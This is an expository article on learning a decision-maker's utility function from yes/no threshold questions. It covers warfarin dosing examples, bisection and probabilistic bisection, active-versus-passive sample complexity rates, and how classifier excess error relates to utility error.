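# Learning a decision-maker's utility function from yes/no answers: how many questions it takes and what skipping uninformative inputs saves

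## What is the learner trying to find out, and what does a yes/no answer reveal?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person values by asking questions and fitting a model to the answers. Economists use it to put a price on things no market sells, such as an unspoilt view. Computer scientists use it to give software a goal. To train a chatbot, for instance, engineers collect human choices between pairs of replies, fit a function that predicts those choices, and train the chatbot to score well on it. In medicine, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked 26 people to choose between pairs of possible outcomes for the US heart-transplant system, and used the answers to optimise a rule for allocating donor hearts.

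Answering questions takes effort. The 26 people who finished that survey answered about 40 questions each on average, and those who gave up left after about eight. Much of the theory is therefore about learning from fewer questions.

In one version of the problem the person only ever answers yes or no, and the cases to ask about turn up on their own, so that whoever is asking can let a case go by in silence. Chen, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Active Learning for Contextual Search with Binary Feedback*, gave this version a mathematical form. It has two parties. The decision-maker is the person whose values are in question and who answers. The learner is the algorithm that chooses what to ask and builds the estimate. (Chen and colleagues use "decision-maker" for the asking side, which can confuse anyone who turns to their paper.)

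### A doctor, a patient and a dose

Suppose the decision-maker is a doctor who prescribes warfarin, a blood thinner. Patients arrive one at a time, each with a recorded weight, age, and creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function). These numbers form the input, a vector x with one entry for each of d features. The doctor has a dose in mind for each patient, and for patients with input x that dose is v(x) on average. The learner has to estimate the whole function v, including its values for patients it never asked about. This v is the utility function, where "utility" means whatever quantity the decision-maker attaches to an input, such as milligrams for a doctor or euros for a buyer.

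The main model takes v to be linear:

v(x) = w·x − μ, where w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

Each weight in w is the change in v when one feature rises by one unit, and the intercept μ shifts every value by the same amount. *A simple formula for predicting the warfarin dose in atrial fibrillation* gives a rule of this form for the maintenance dose in milligrams a day: 3 + 0.02 × weight (kg) − 0.02 × age (years) − 0.4 × creatinine (mg/dL). The dose for a 70-year-old who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL is 2.6 mg a day. In the notation above, the weights in w are 0.02, −0.02 and −0.4, and μ is −3.

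In real dosing, calculated and actual doses correlated at only about 0.41, so the formula accounts for roughly a sixth of the variation between patients. Researchers assume linearity partly because the alternative looks hopeless. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that if two people's utilities need only rise with each feature, finding the best outcome for the pair can require exponentially more information as the number of features grows. The linear assumption also held up tolerably in their survey, where the function fitted to each participant predicted about 76% of that person's answers to ten new questions. For the 13 participants who had written explanations of their choices, language models given those explanations did no better than the linear function.

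The doctor will not settle on exactly the same dose each time a similar patient walks in. The model therefore adds noise: on a particular occasion the doctor's valuation is u = v(x) + ξ, where ξ is a fresh random draw. Chen and colleagues require little of this noise. It is as likely to push the valuation up as down, and values near zero are neither vanishingly rare nor infinitely concentrated. (Strictly, this makes v(x) the doctor's median dose. Median and average coincide when the noise is symmetric.)

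The learner never sees u. It picks a number b, called the level, and asks the doctor a threshold question: is this patient's dose at least b? The doctor says yes if u ≥ b and no otherwise. In the clinic, the question would sound more like "Would b milligrams be too low for her?"

### Why not ask for the number?

A doctor could presumably just name a dose, but people are bad at naming many other quantities directly. The classic evidence comes from perception. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews experiments in which people hear or see one item from a set and must say which one it is. In the studies it lists, people identifying tones by pitch convey at most about 2.3 bits of information, equivalent to naming about five tones without error, however many tones the set contains. Yet the same people easily tell neighbouring tones apart when they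 hear them side by side.

Chen and colleagues cite this line of work to justify threshold questions, but the fit is imperfect. The experiments show that people are good at comparing two things that are both in front of them, whereas a threshold question requires a person to compare an absolute number with a private sense of the right amount.

Surveys about money have a different reason to use yes/no questions. When a company asks residents how much compensation they would need to accept a wind farm nearby, those who can name any figure have a motive to name a large one, while those who can only vote for or against a stated offer do not. Fanghella, Fezzi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Single Binary Choice Format for Eliciting Willingness to Accept*, tested this in French municipalities that an energy company had picked out as possible sites. Some residents voted on a single offer, drawn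 at random from nine amounts between €0 and €15,000. Others named their own figure, and the named figures came out much higher. This remained true even when the researchers explained that the eventual payment would not depend on anyone's answer, so strategic answering may not fully explain the difference. Each vote carries less information than a named figure, so the researchers put about 70% of their sample into the yes/no format.

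Effort also affects the choice of question format. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) use only thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings and pairwise choices because these keep the mental load low. Papers differ somewhat on which of the two is easier. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that researchers favour pairwise choices because they assume people find them easier than absolute scores, while *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) describes ratings as easier to collect and comparisons as closer to how people judge.

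### What one answer reveals

Suppose the learner asks about 2 mg and the doctor says yes. The learner knows that u was at least 2 on that occasion, but not whether it was 2.1 or 6. A single answer shows which side of b the valuation is on, but not how far it is from b.

Because of the noise, even the side is uncertain as far as v(x) is concerned. How uncertain depends on how far b lies from v(x). Take the patient whose average dose is 2.6 mg and suppose the noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails, with a scale s of 0.5 mg. The chance of a yes is then 1 / (1 + e^(−(v(x) − b)/s)):

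| Proposed dose b | v(x) − b | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 mg | +2.0 mg | 98.2% |
| 1.6 mg | +1.0 mg | 88.1% |
| 2.1 mg | +0.5 mg | 73.1% |
| 2.5 mg | +0.1 mg | 55.0% |
| 2.6 mg | 0 | 50.0% |
| 3.1 mg | −0.5 mg | 26.9% |
| 4.6 mg | −2.0 mg | 1.8% |

The learner gets more information by asking about a dose of 2.6 mg, where yes and no are equally likely, than about 0.6 mg, where it can predict the answer without asking. Suppose the doctor's average dose for this patient were 2.7 mg instead of 2.6. The chance of a yes at 2.6 mg would rise from 50% to 55%, and a few hundred repeated answers would begin to reveal the difference. At 0.6 mg it would rise from 98.2% to 98.5%, and the learner would need many times more answers to notice.

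The same holds when the level is fixed and the patients vary. At b = 2.6 mg, a yes and a no are equally likely for every patient with w·x − μ = 2.6. By the warfarin formula, these patients include the 70-year-old who weighs 70 kg and an 80-year-old who weighs 80 kg and has the same creatinine. They form the boundary, which is a straight line if there are two features and a flat surface if there are more. A patient's distance from the boundary is the margin. The larger the margin, the more predictable the answer at that level.

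None of this depends on the logistic curve. Under the conditions that Chen and colleagues set, the chance of a yes passes through one half exactly where v(x) = b and approaches it smoothly from both sides. So a learner that doesn't know the shape of the noise can still conclude that v(x) = b wherever yes and no are equally likely.

### Questions that compare two options

Much of the literature uses comparison questions instead: do you prefer this option to that one? These are threshold questions in disguise. The decision-maker prefers x to x′ when v(x) − v(x′) plus noise is positive, and

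v(x) − v(x′) = (w·x − μ) − (w·x′ − μ) = w·(x − x′).

A comparison question is a threshold question about the difference between the two options, with the threshold fixed at zero and no intercept. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses this form. Adding logistic noise gives the Bradley–Terry model, a standard choice in ranking, and adding Gaussian noise gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model. In both models, two options of equal utility are equally likely to be chosen.

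The intercept cancels out when two cases are compared, so no number of comparisons will recover it. A doctor who only says which of two patients needs the higher dose reveals how age trades off against weight, but not how many milligrams either patient needs. Comparisons also don't reveal the units of utility, since Goldberger and Rudi point out that doubling every utility and halving the precision of the answers leaves the probability of each answer unchanged. Zilberstein and colleagues set the scale by convention, making each participant's weights add up to one, which is enough for ranking policies. A threshold question with a stated level b does provide units, because b is in milligrams.

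Thumbs-up ratings fall in between. Goldberger and Rudi model a thumbs-up as a comparison with the rater's own threshold, which the learner does not know and which may differ between raters. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) shows that a fine ranking of items requires more coarse ratings with unknown thresholds than comparisons, even when raters make no mistakes.

### What the learner may choose

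How quickly the learner closes in on v depends on what it controls, and papers differ on this more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

The learner may control the level. In the wind-farm survey, the opening offers were random and did not depend on earlier residents' answers. A learner that can set the level can base it on earlier answers. For example, after a yes at 2 mg, it can try 3 mg on the next patient.

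The learner may also control whom to ask about. Chen and colleagues give the example of a radiotherapy trial in which volunteers contact the lab, and the lab records their profiles and can turn away anyone who closely resembles a person it has already tested. Turning a volunteer away costs almost nothing compared with running the experiment. Their other example is a hired expert who says whether a guess at a task's difficulty is too high or too low. The learner doesn't need to ask the expert about a task much like the last one. This freedom is called skipping, and its benefit depends on a good rule for which inputs to skip.

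The learner's most powerful option is to compose the input itself. Ge and colleagues study a learner that constructs each pair of options so that every answer cuts the remaining range of possible weights roughly in half. The heart-transplant survey similarly used hypothetical outcomes that no existing policy had to produce. This would also work for a doctor answering on paper, except that the ideal next question might concern a 95-year-old who weighs 140 kg and has perfect kidneys, about whom the doctor has no firm opinion. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the common complaint that made-up questions can be uninterpretable, but respond that researchers have generated useful artificial examples for tasks such as text classification. In a trial, the learner cannot compose inputs, because a lab cannot obtain a patient with a chosen age and kidney function on demand. Chen and colleagues therefore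 rule this option out, and their learner can only choose the level and skip inputs.

A passive learner has none of these freedoms. It asks about every input that arrives and does not adapt its questions to earlier answers. Ge and colleagues also call their baseline passive, but they compare it with a learner that composes questions rather than one that skips inputs, so the gap between "passive" and "active" in their paper does not measure what skipping saves.

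### The target and the count

When the learner can skip inputs, we count both the questions it asks (the query count, n) and the inputs it sees, including those it skips (the input count, m). A passive learner asks about every input, so m = n. A learner that sees 1,000 patients and asks about 200 of them has m = 1,000 and n = 200. Chen and colleagues aim to make n small, but they also want to keep m reasonable because volunteers may run short.

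The learner must produce an estimate v̂ whose utility error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The utility error is the largest gap between v̂(x) and v(x) over all allowed inputs. In the formal model, these are all vectors x of length at most 1, after the features are rescaled. With ε = 0.25 mg and δ = 0.05, the estimate must be within a quarter of a milligram of the doctor's average dose for every allowed patient, and the procedure may fail in at most one run out of twenty. A run can fail because of which patients happen to arrive or because of noise in the answers.

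This requirement is stricter than doing well on average or predicting the doctor's answers. If every question were about 0.6 mg, a learner could guess "yes" each time and almost always be right while knowing almost nothing about v.

Results in this field are usually stated as rates, which describe how a count grows as ε shrinks. The notation n = O(1/ε²) means that n is at most some constant times 1/ε² once ε is small enough, and n = Ω(1/ε³) means that n is at least some constant times 1/ε³. A tilde, as in Õ(1/ε²), means that the rate also leaves out logarithmic factors and their powers. Chen and colleagues sometimes use it to leave out the dependence on the number of features d as well.

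In this notation, their main claim is that a learner that skips inputs needs Õ(1/ε²) questions, picked from Õ(1/ε³) arriving inputs, while a passive learner needs Ω(1/ε³). To halve the error, the learner that skips must ask about four times as many questions, and the passive learner at least about eight times as many. Zilberstein and colleagues give a lower bound of Ω(d log(1/ε)) for comparison questions with error-free answers. This bound grows by only a fixed number of questions each time the error halves. These rates leave out the constants, so the doctor cannot tell from a rate alone whether the job will take two hundred questions or two million.

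## How many answers does it take to find a single threshold?

The constants that rates leave out are easy to work out when only one number is unknown. Suppose an emergency room doctor decides whether to treat each patient for a heart attack. A model trained on past records already gives q(x), the probability that a patient with input x is having one. The learner has to find how high that probability must be before this doctor treats. Two doctors can agree that a patient's risk is 20% and still decide differently, because one is more afraid of missing a heart attack and the other of treating a healthy person.

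Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, ask how many decisions it takes to recover that number. They study inverse decision theory, which uses a decision-maker's choices to infer how bad they consider different mistakes. Davies and Swartz had earlier applied the idea to doctors with a few test results, but did not work out how many decisions the method needs.

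### Why the doctor's choices switch at one point

A decision can turn out in four ways. The doctor treats a sick patient or a healthy one, or sends home a sick patient or a healthy one, and each outcome has a cost. Laidlaw and Russell show that only one combination of the four costs affects the doctor's choices:

c = A / (A + B)

Here A is the utility lost by treating a healthy person instead of sending them home, and B is the utility lost by sending a sick person home instead of treating them. If B is nine times A, then c = 0.1. After rescaling, the loss is c for a needless treatment, 1 − c for a missed heart attack, and 0 for a correct decision.

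Now take a patient with probability q. Treatment is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is c(1 − q). Sending the patient home has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. Treating is at least as good when

c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q, which is c − cq ≤ q − cq, which is c ≤ q.

A doctor who minimises expected loss therefore treats when q(x) is above c and doesn't when it is below. When q(x) equals c, the two choices have the same expected loss.

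The expected saving from treating is (1 − c)q − c(1 − q) = q − c. This is the linear model again, with v(x) = q(x) − c. Its one feature, q(x), has a known weight of 1, so the only unknown is the intercept, −c. Each decision is a yes/no answer to the threshold question "is treating this patient worth at least zero?", and an error of ε in c causes an error of ε in v(x) for every patient.

### Learning by watching

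A passive learner sees the patients who happen to arrive and whether the doctor treats each one. It can pick any estimate of c that fits all the decisions, which means the estimate is above q(x) for every patient sent home and no higher than q(x) for every patient treated.

That estimate is sure to be within ε of c once the learner has seen two particular patients: one with q between c and c + ε, whom the doctor treated, and one with q between c − ε and c, whom the doctor sent home. Let p_c be the density of patients around c, so that each arrival has a chance of at least p_c·ε of landing in either strip. The chance that m arrivals all miss a given strip is at most (1 − p_c·ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−m·p_c·ε). Keeping this below δ/2 for each strip gives Laidlaw and Russell's bound:

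m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c·ε)

If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the density p_c is 1. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner then needs 369 decisions. If patients near c are ten times rarer (p_c = 0.1), it needs 3,689.

A cleverer analysis of the same decisions wouldn't help much. Laidlaw and Russell construct a problem in which any method with fewer than ln(1/(2δ)) / (8·p_c·ε) decisions misses by ε or more with probability above δ. For the numbers above, 28 decisions are too few. The gap between 28 and 369 is wide, but both bounds grow as 1/ε.

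When p_c is zero, the learner cannot reliably find c. If every patient is either certainly having a heart attack or certainly not, every doctor treats the first group and sends the second home, whatever their c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that, for any method and any ε below 1/4, there is some value of c that the method misses by ε or more at least half the time, no matter how many decisions it sees. In their quarantine example, nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test, so that decision reveals nothing about how an official weighs freedom of movement against public health. A decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result is more informative because people disagree about it. When only some risk levels are missing, the learner still cannot distinguish some values of c. For example, if no patient's risk lies between 5% and 60%, it cannot tell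 a doctor with c = 0.1 from one with c = 0.5.

This result was surprising because researchers who infer people's goals from their behaviour had tended to see uncertainty as an extra difficulty. Uncertainty about the patient's condition helps the learner here, but inconsistency in the doctor's own answers makes learning harder.

### Choosing which cases to ask about

Most of the 369 decisions are wasted on patients far from c. A learner that can choose its cases needs far fewer questions if it uses bisection. Suppose c is 0.3. The learner first asks about a patient with a risk of 0.5. The doctor would treat, so c is at most 0.5. The learner then asks about a risk of 0.25, and the doctor would not treat. The next four questions, at 0.375, 0.3125, 0.28125 and 0.296875, get the answers yes, yes, no and no. After these six questions, c must lie between 0.296875 and 0.3125, and the midpoint of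 that range is within 0.01 of c.

In general, the error after n questions is at most 2^−(n+1), as Castro and Nowak note in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* before turning to harder cases.

| Error allowed in c | Decisions watched (δ = 0.05, p_c = 1) | Questions by bisection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 369 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 3,689 | 9 |
| 0.0001 | 36,889 | 13 |

Bisection also has no failure probability, and it doesn't matter how common patients near c are, provided the learner can find or describe one.

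A learner that can't choose its patients can get most of this saving by skipping those whose answers it can infer. If the doctor has treated someone at 0.4 and sent someone home at 0.2, the doctor would also treat a patient at 0.7 and send home one at 0.1, so the learner needs to ask only about patients between 0.2 and 0.4. After 369 arrivals, it has narrowed c to the same range as a learner that asked about all of them. When risks are spread evenly, the k-th arrival falls in the open gap with probability 2/(k + 1), averaged over possible values of c. Adding up these probabilities shows that skipping reduces the expected query count from 369 to about 11, while the input count stays at 369.

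### When some answers are wrong

All of this assumes that the doctor never answers incorrectly. One wrong answer makes plain bisection fail, because the learner discards the half that contains c and never goes back to it.

Probabilistic bisection, which goes back to work by Horstein in 1963, avoids this by never ruling out any part of the interval. The learner represents its belief about c as a probability density on the interval from 0 to 1. It asks at the median τ of that density, so c is equally likely to lie on either side. Suppose each answer is right with a known probability p. A "yes" suggests that c is at or below τ, so the learner multiplies the density below τ by 2p and the density above τ by 2(1 − p). After a "no" it does the reverse. This is Bayes' rule, and the factor of 2 keeps the total probability at one.

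With p = 0.75 and no initial idea of where c is, the first two steps might go as follows:

| | Density from 0 to 1/3 | Density from 1/3 to 1/2 | Density from 1/2 to 1 | Next question at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| After "yes" at 0.500 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| After "no" at 0.333 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.444 |

If the first "yes" was a mistake and c is really 0.6, the region above 1/2 has lost only half its weight, and later answers can restore it. With p = 1, the update removes all the weight from one side, and the method is ordinary bisection. *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) credits Waeber and colleagues with proving that asking at the median is an optimal policy.

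The error still shrinks geometrically, only more slowly. Castro and Nowak give a bound for a close relative of the method, due to Burnashev and Zigangirov, which places its questions on a grid. If p = 1/2 + h, the average error after n questions is at most

2 × (1/2 + 1/2·√(1 − 4h²))^(n/2)

When one answer in four is wrong (h = 0.25), the bound falls below 0.01 after 153 questions and halves with every 20 more. A passive learner facing the same kind of mistakes still has an error of order 1/n.

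### When answers fade to a coin flip

A fixed error rate is a strange assumption about a person, since it means the doctor is as likely to err on a patient just above the threshold as on one far above it. Under the noise model described earlier, bisection becomes less reliable because its questions move towards the threshold, where answers are closest to 50–50.

Suppose the chance of a yes rises linearly near the threshold, with slope s, and the learner wants to tell a threshold at c from one at c + ε. For a case close to both, the chance of a yes differs by about sε between the two possibilities. The share of yeses in n answers to that case has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). The learner can detect the difference once this error is about as small as sε, which takes about 1/(4s²ε²) answers.

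For the warfarin example, with a slope of 0.5 per milligram and a shift of 0.1 mg, the formula gives 100 answers for a first hint of the difference. It takes a few hundred answers to be confident that the difference is there.

Statisticians reach the same result with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, for one hypothesis against another. When both hypotheses put the chance of a "yes" near one half, the divergence is about twice the square of the difference between the two chances, here 2s²ε². Evidence from separate answers adds up, and the learner needs a total of about one. So a learner that asks only near the threshold needs on the order of 1/ε² answers.

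A passive learner can't choose to ask only near the threshold. Of n random cases, about nε land within ε of it (taking the density as one). If only those cases carry evidence, about ε² each, the total is about nε × ε² = nε³, so the learner needs n to be around 1/ε³. Castro and Nowak make this argument in a remark after one of their proofs. They compare two curves for the chance of a yes that differ only in a narrow strip beside the threshold, so an answer from outside the strip gives no evidence about which curve is true.

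The 1/ε³ figure follows only under that last condition, because a passive learner given the exact shape of the curve can extrapolate from distant cases.

A learner that cannot choose its cases can skip the uninformative ones and wait for useful ones. Only about a fraction ε of arriving cases is useful, so collecting 1/ε² useful answers means seeing about 1/ε³ cases and skipping nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues claim the same exponents for their many-feature problem, and with one feature they follow from this short calculation. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the learner still has to see a million cases, but skipping reduces the number of questions from a million to 10,000.

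How sharply the answers become reliable away from the threshold matters a great deal. Ramdas, Póczos and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Active Learning With Uniform Feature Noise*, state the best possible rates for a chance of yes that moves away from one half like the distance to the power k − 1. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, they amount to this:

| Chance of "yes" near the threshold | Answers needed, cases chosen | Answers needed, cases random |
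|---|---|---|
| Jumps past one half (k = 1) | log(1/ε) | 1/ε |
| Moves in a straight line (k = 2) | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ |
| Moves like the squared distance (k = 3) | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁵ |

Choosing cases saves a factor of about 1/ε in every row, because a fraction of about ε of random cases fall near the threshold, whatever the noise. The saving is most striking with a jump, where the count barely grows as ε shrinks instead of growing as 1/ε. With flat curves, both counts are so large that the saving may have little practical use.

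Castro and Nowak tested the straight-line case in 1,000 simulated runs, each with a randomly drawn threshold. They measured excess error, which here scales as the square of the threshold error. As the theory predicts, it fell as 1/n when the learner chose its cases and as n^(−2/3) when it did not. The learner that chose its cases had lower excess error at every sample size.

### Getting to 1/ε² in practice

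Advice to ask only near the threshold doesn't help much when the threshold's location is still unknown. Castro and Nowak's algorithm moves its questions toward the threshold gradually, but its guarantee requires the steepness of the curve to be known, and a badly chosen update can slow the algorithm down.

Ramdas and Singh (2015), in *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization*, remove that requirement. Their learner spreads a batch of questions evenly over the current range, estimates the threshold, narrows the range to half its width around that estimate, and repeats with a batch of the same size. This method reaches the best rate even when the learner doesn't know how the noise behaves.

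Two batches of measurements can be enough to estimate a threshold accurately. In *A two-stage hybrid procedure for estimating an inverse regression function*, Tang, Banerjee and Michailidis (2011) estimate where a rising curve crosses a given height, using noisy numerical measurements instead of yes/no answers. The first batch covers the whole range and gives an estimate with error of order n^(−1/3), assuming little more than that the curve rises smoothly. The learner then takes the second batch at just two points, one on either side of that estimate, and draws a straight line between the averages, which reduces the error to order n^(−1/2). They warn that the method only works if the experimenter can take measurements at any chosen value, which isn't possible when the variable is time, for instance, because nobody can go back for a second batch.

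Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation*, keep probabilistic bisection and repair its weak point by repetition. The learner asks about the same point again and again, counting +1 for each yes and −1 for each no, until the lead after m answers reaches

√(2m·(ln(m + 1) − ln γ))

The learner then treats the majority answer as a single answer, which is wrong with probability at most γ/2, and updates its belief once. For γ = 0.1, ten unanimous answers are enough. After 100 mixed answers, the learner needs a split of at least 69 to 31.

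The error shrinks geometrically with the number of different points tested. But points nearer the threshold need more repetitions, since a point at distance Δ from it takes somewhat more than 1/Δ² answers to settle. Frazier and colleagues prove that the error after T total answers falls at a rate arbitrarily close to, but not quite, T^(−1/2), so reaching an error of ε again takes about 1/ε² answers. *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* also repeats questions, and uses the repeats to estimate how reliable the answers at each point are.

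Repeating a question works better with a computer simulation than with a doctor, who will remember answering it a minute ago. With people, the learner would have to ask about different patients with about the same risk.

### A game between doctor and learner

Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023) model the doctor's problem as a game in *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*. In each round the learner picks a case with any probability τ, and the doctor says whether they would act. At the end both players receive the same reward, which is the negative of the distance between the learner's estimate and the doctor's threshold. Only the doctor knows the threshold, and the doctor may answer in whatever way best teaches the learner, even if that differs from how they would decide in the clinic.

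The paper's first theorem covers a doctor who can answer perfectly. If the learner starts from a uniform belief, no pair of strategies does better on average, for any number of rounds, than the doctor answering honestly and the learner bisecting. The proof uses the fact that the best estimate under this reward is the median of the learner's belief. If c is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length one, a question at τ leaves an interval of expected length τ² + (1 − τ)², which is smallest at τ = 1/2.

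Robertson and colleagues correctly describe this as an exponential improvement on inverse decision theory, as the drop from 369 to 6 illustrates. The doctor in this theorem only answers honestly, so the whole gain comes from letting the learner pick the cases rather than from cooperation as such. Laidlaw and Russell chose to watch decisions partly because a learner often has no chance to ask questions, and this improvement does not help a learner in that position.

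For a doctor who errs at a fixed rate, Robertson and colleagues take over the result that probabilistic bisection converges geometrically. (The pseudocode in their paper shifts the belief the wrong way after each answer. The update described above is the correct one.)

The remaining theorem covers a much wider range of people, because it requires only that the chance of a yes rises with τ. The paper shows that anyone who answers this way behaves as if drawing a new threshold from some fixed distribution for each case. This includes a doctor who sometimes slips, a panel of doctors who disagree and take turns answering, and in many cases a doctor who ignores some of the evidence. The learner then looks for the median of those thresholds, or another chosen percentile.

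If the doctor thinks the right threshold is different from that median, they may have to answer some cases differently from how they would treat them, to steer the learner to the threshold they have in mind. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the number of such cases measures the gap between describing a preference and acting on it.

To handle unreliable answers, they add a voting step. The learner shows several cases with similar τ, keeps a running tally, and stops when it reaches Frazier and colleagues' limit. The majority then counts as one fairly reliable answer. The final estimate averages all the points asked about, with more weight on those that took longer to settle, since these are probably closest to the threshold. If the reliability of an answer exceeds one half by at least a constant times |τ − c|^g, for some g above 1, then the error after T answers shrinks at least as fast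 as T^(−a) for any a below 1/(2g). In the straight-line case g can be arbitrarily close to 1, so the rate is again just short of T^(−1/2) and no longer geometric.

These guarantees are for the long run. With γ = 0.1, a budget of 30 answers buys at most three votes.

### What happened in the tests

Robertson and colleagues tested the method on simulated decision-makers, using 10,000 artificial cases whose probabilities follow a logistic curve. They allowed the learner 30 answers. To ask about a particular τ, the learner picked a case at random from the 20 nearest. One decision-maker flipped a quarter of its answers. Another drew a new threshold each time, like a panel whose members take turns. A third used slightly wrong weights on the features, and so misjudged the probabilities. Over 30 repetitions, the error fell faster for all three when the learner chose the cases than when it took them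 at random.

In a separate test, the learner used 30 answers for each of several percentiles and recovered the whole curve of how often the decision-maker says yes. It seems to have done less well where their thresholds rarely fall.

They also used a real dataset of 569 breast tumours, each with 30 measured features. The decision-makers were again simulated, and each based its decisions on a random subset of the features. The average errors in the estimated threshold over 30 runs were:

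| Features used | Random cases, 15 answers | Random cases, 30 answers | Chosen cases, 15 answers | Chosen cases, 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.176 | 0.174 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 25 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 30 | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.048 | 0.047 |

Choosing the cases cuts the error by a factor of 2.5 to 4, but the second 15 answers help surprisingly little. With random cases, the error should in theory roughly halve for a perfect decision-maker, yet it hardly changes. If the tumours' probabilities were spread evenly, a learner that guessed the middle of the remaining gap would have an average error of about 0.03 after 15 random answers, far below the 0.17 to 0.19 in the table. The error is probably higher because most of the tumours are clearly benign or clearly malignant, so p_c is small and random cases are mostly uninformative. Chosen cases may stop helping for a related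 reason, since a pool of 569 tumours soon runs out of borderline ones.

The "true" threshold in this test was the estimate that ordinary inverse decision theory gives from the whole training set, not anyone's actual preference. So the table shows how quickly each method gets to the answer that the older method would reach with all the data. No human subjects took part in the experiments, as Robertson and colleagues acknowledge, and real doctors may err in ways the simulations leave out.

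Both versions of inverse decision theory also need a model that already gives the probability for each case. Laidlaw and Russell concede that in practice nobody knows these probabilities exactly. The model makes the problem one-dimensional by putting all the patients in a single order, so the learner only has to find where the answers change. In the warfarin problem, the learner starts without such an order because it doesn't know how the doctor weighs age against body weight or kidney function. The boundary is then a line or a surface, and there is no midpoint to ask about. Frazier and colleagues left open whether probabilistic bisection can work in more than one dimension.

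## How does classifier accuracy translate into error in the utility function?

A learner cannot find a line or a surface by bisection, but it can fit one to the answers. Suppose it asks the doctor the same threshold question, "is this patient's dose at least 2.6 mg?", about many patients and finds the line that best separates the yeses from the noes. This line defines a linear classifier, which predicts "yes" for every input on one side of a flat boundary and "no" for every input on the other. The learner can test the classifier by comparing its predictions with the doctor's answers about new patients. But a classifier that predicts those answers well can still give a poor estimate of v, which is what the learner is trying to find.

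The best possible classifier for level b, called the Bayes classifier, predicts the more likely answer at every input, which means it predicts yes exactly when v(x) ≥ b. Even this classifier gets many predictions wrong, because answers near the boundary are close to coin flips. An accuracy of 70% could therefore be poor if the doctor answers consistently, or close to the best possible if the doctor answers erratically.

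### Disagreement and excess error

Separating the classifier's faults from noise in the doctor's answers requires comparing the learner's classifier with the best one. Disagreement is the share of inputs on which the two classifiers make different predictions. Excess error, which Chen and colleagues use, is the learner's classifier's error rate minus that of the best classifier.

Excess error and disagreement differ because some wrong predictions reduce accuracy more than others. Suppose the doctor would say yes to a certain patient 53% of the time. Predicting yes is wrong 47% of the time and predicting no is wrong 53% of the time, so a classifier that predicts no loses only six percentage points of accuracy on that patient. If the doctor would say yes 95% of the time, the same mistake loses 90 points. In general, when the chance of a yes is p, the loss is |2p − 1|. Excess error adds up these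 losses over the inputs where the classifiers disagree, while disagreement counts each of those inputs in full.

Ge and colleagues give an extreme example for comparison questions. They prove that when answers are noisy, no method can efficiently learn to predict a person's true preferences for every possible distribution of questions. In their proof, every question is about the same pair of options, which are almost tied. If the person picks the better option 50.01% of the time, a learner that guesses the wrong one disagrees with the true preference on 100% of questions, but its excess error in predicting answers is only 0.02 percentage points. The learner would need tens of millions of answers to find out which option is better.

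### A tilted line on a disc

Both measures can be calculated exactly in a simple case. The inputs have two features and are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1. The weight vector w has length 1, and the noise is uniform on [−1, 1]. The question is balanced, so its boundary runs through the centre of the disc.

The signed distance of an input x from the true boundary is t = w·x, which is positive on the yes side. The doctor says yes when t + ξ ≥ 0, which has probability (1 + t)/2. A prediction on the wrong side of the boundary is therefore less likely to be correct, by |t|, than one on the right side. The best classifier is right with probability (1 + |t|)/2 at each input, and the average of |t| over the disc is 4/(3π), or about 0.424, so its overall accuracy is 71.2%.

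Now tilt the boundary by θ radians about the centre. The two classifiers disagree only in two opposite wedges, each with angle θ out of a full turn of 2π, so

disagreement = 2θ/(2π) = θ/π.

For the excess error, take a point in a wedge at distance r from the centre and angle φ from the true boundary. Its cost is |t| = r sin φ. Adding up this cost over both wedges and dividing by the area of the disc gives

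excess error = (2/π) × ∫₀¹ r² dr × ∫₀^θ sin φ dφ = (2/(3π)) × (1 − cos θ) ≈ θ²/(3π).

The square appears because doubling the tilt doubles both the number of disputed inputs and their average distance from the true boundary. Doubling that distance also doubles the average loss from getting one wrong.

If the learner knows the intercept and the length of w, its utility error is the length of ŵ − w, which is 2 sin(θ/2), or about θ.

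| Tilt θ | Disagreement | Accuracy with noise | Accuracy without noise | Utility error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71.22% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 71.22% | 99.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 71.11% | 96.8% | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 6.4% | 70.80% | 93.6% | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 12.7% | 69.55% | 87.3% | 0.40 |

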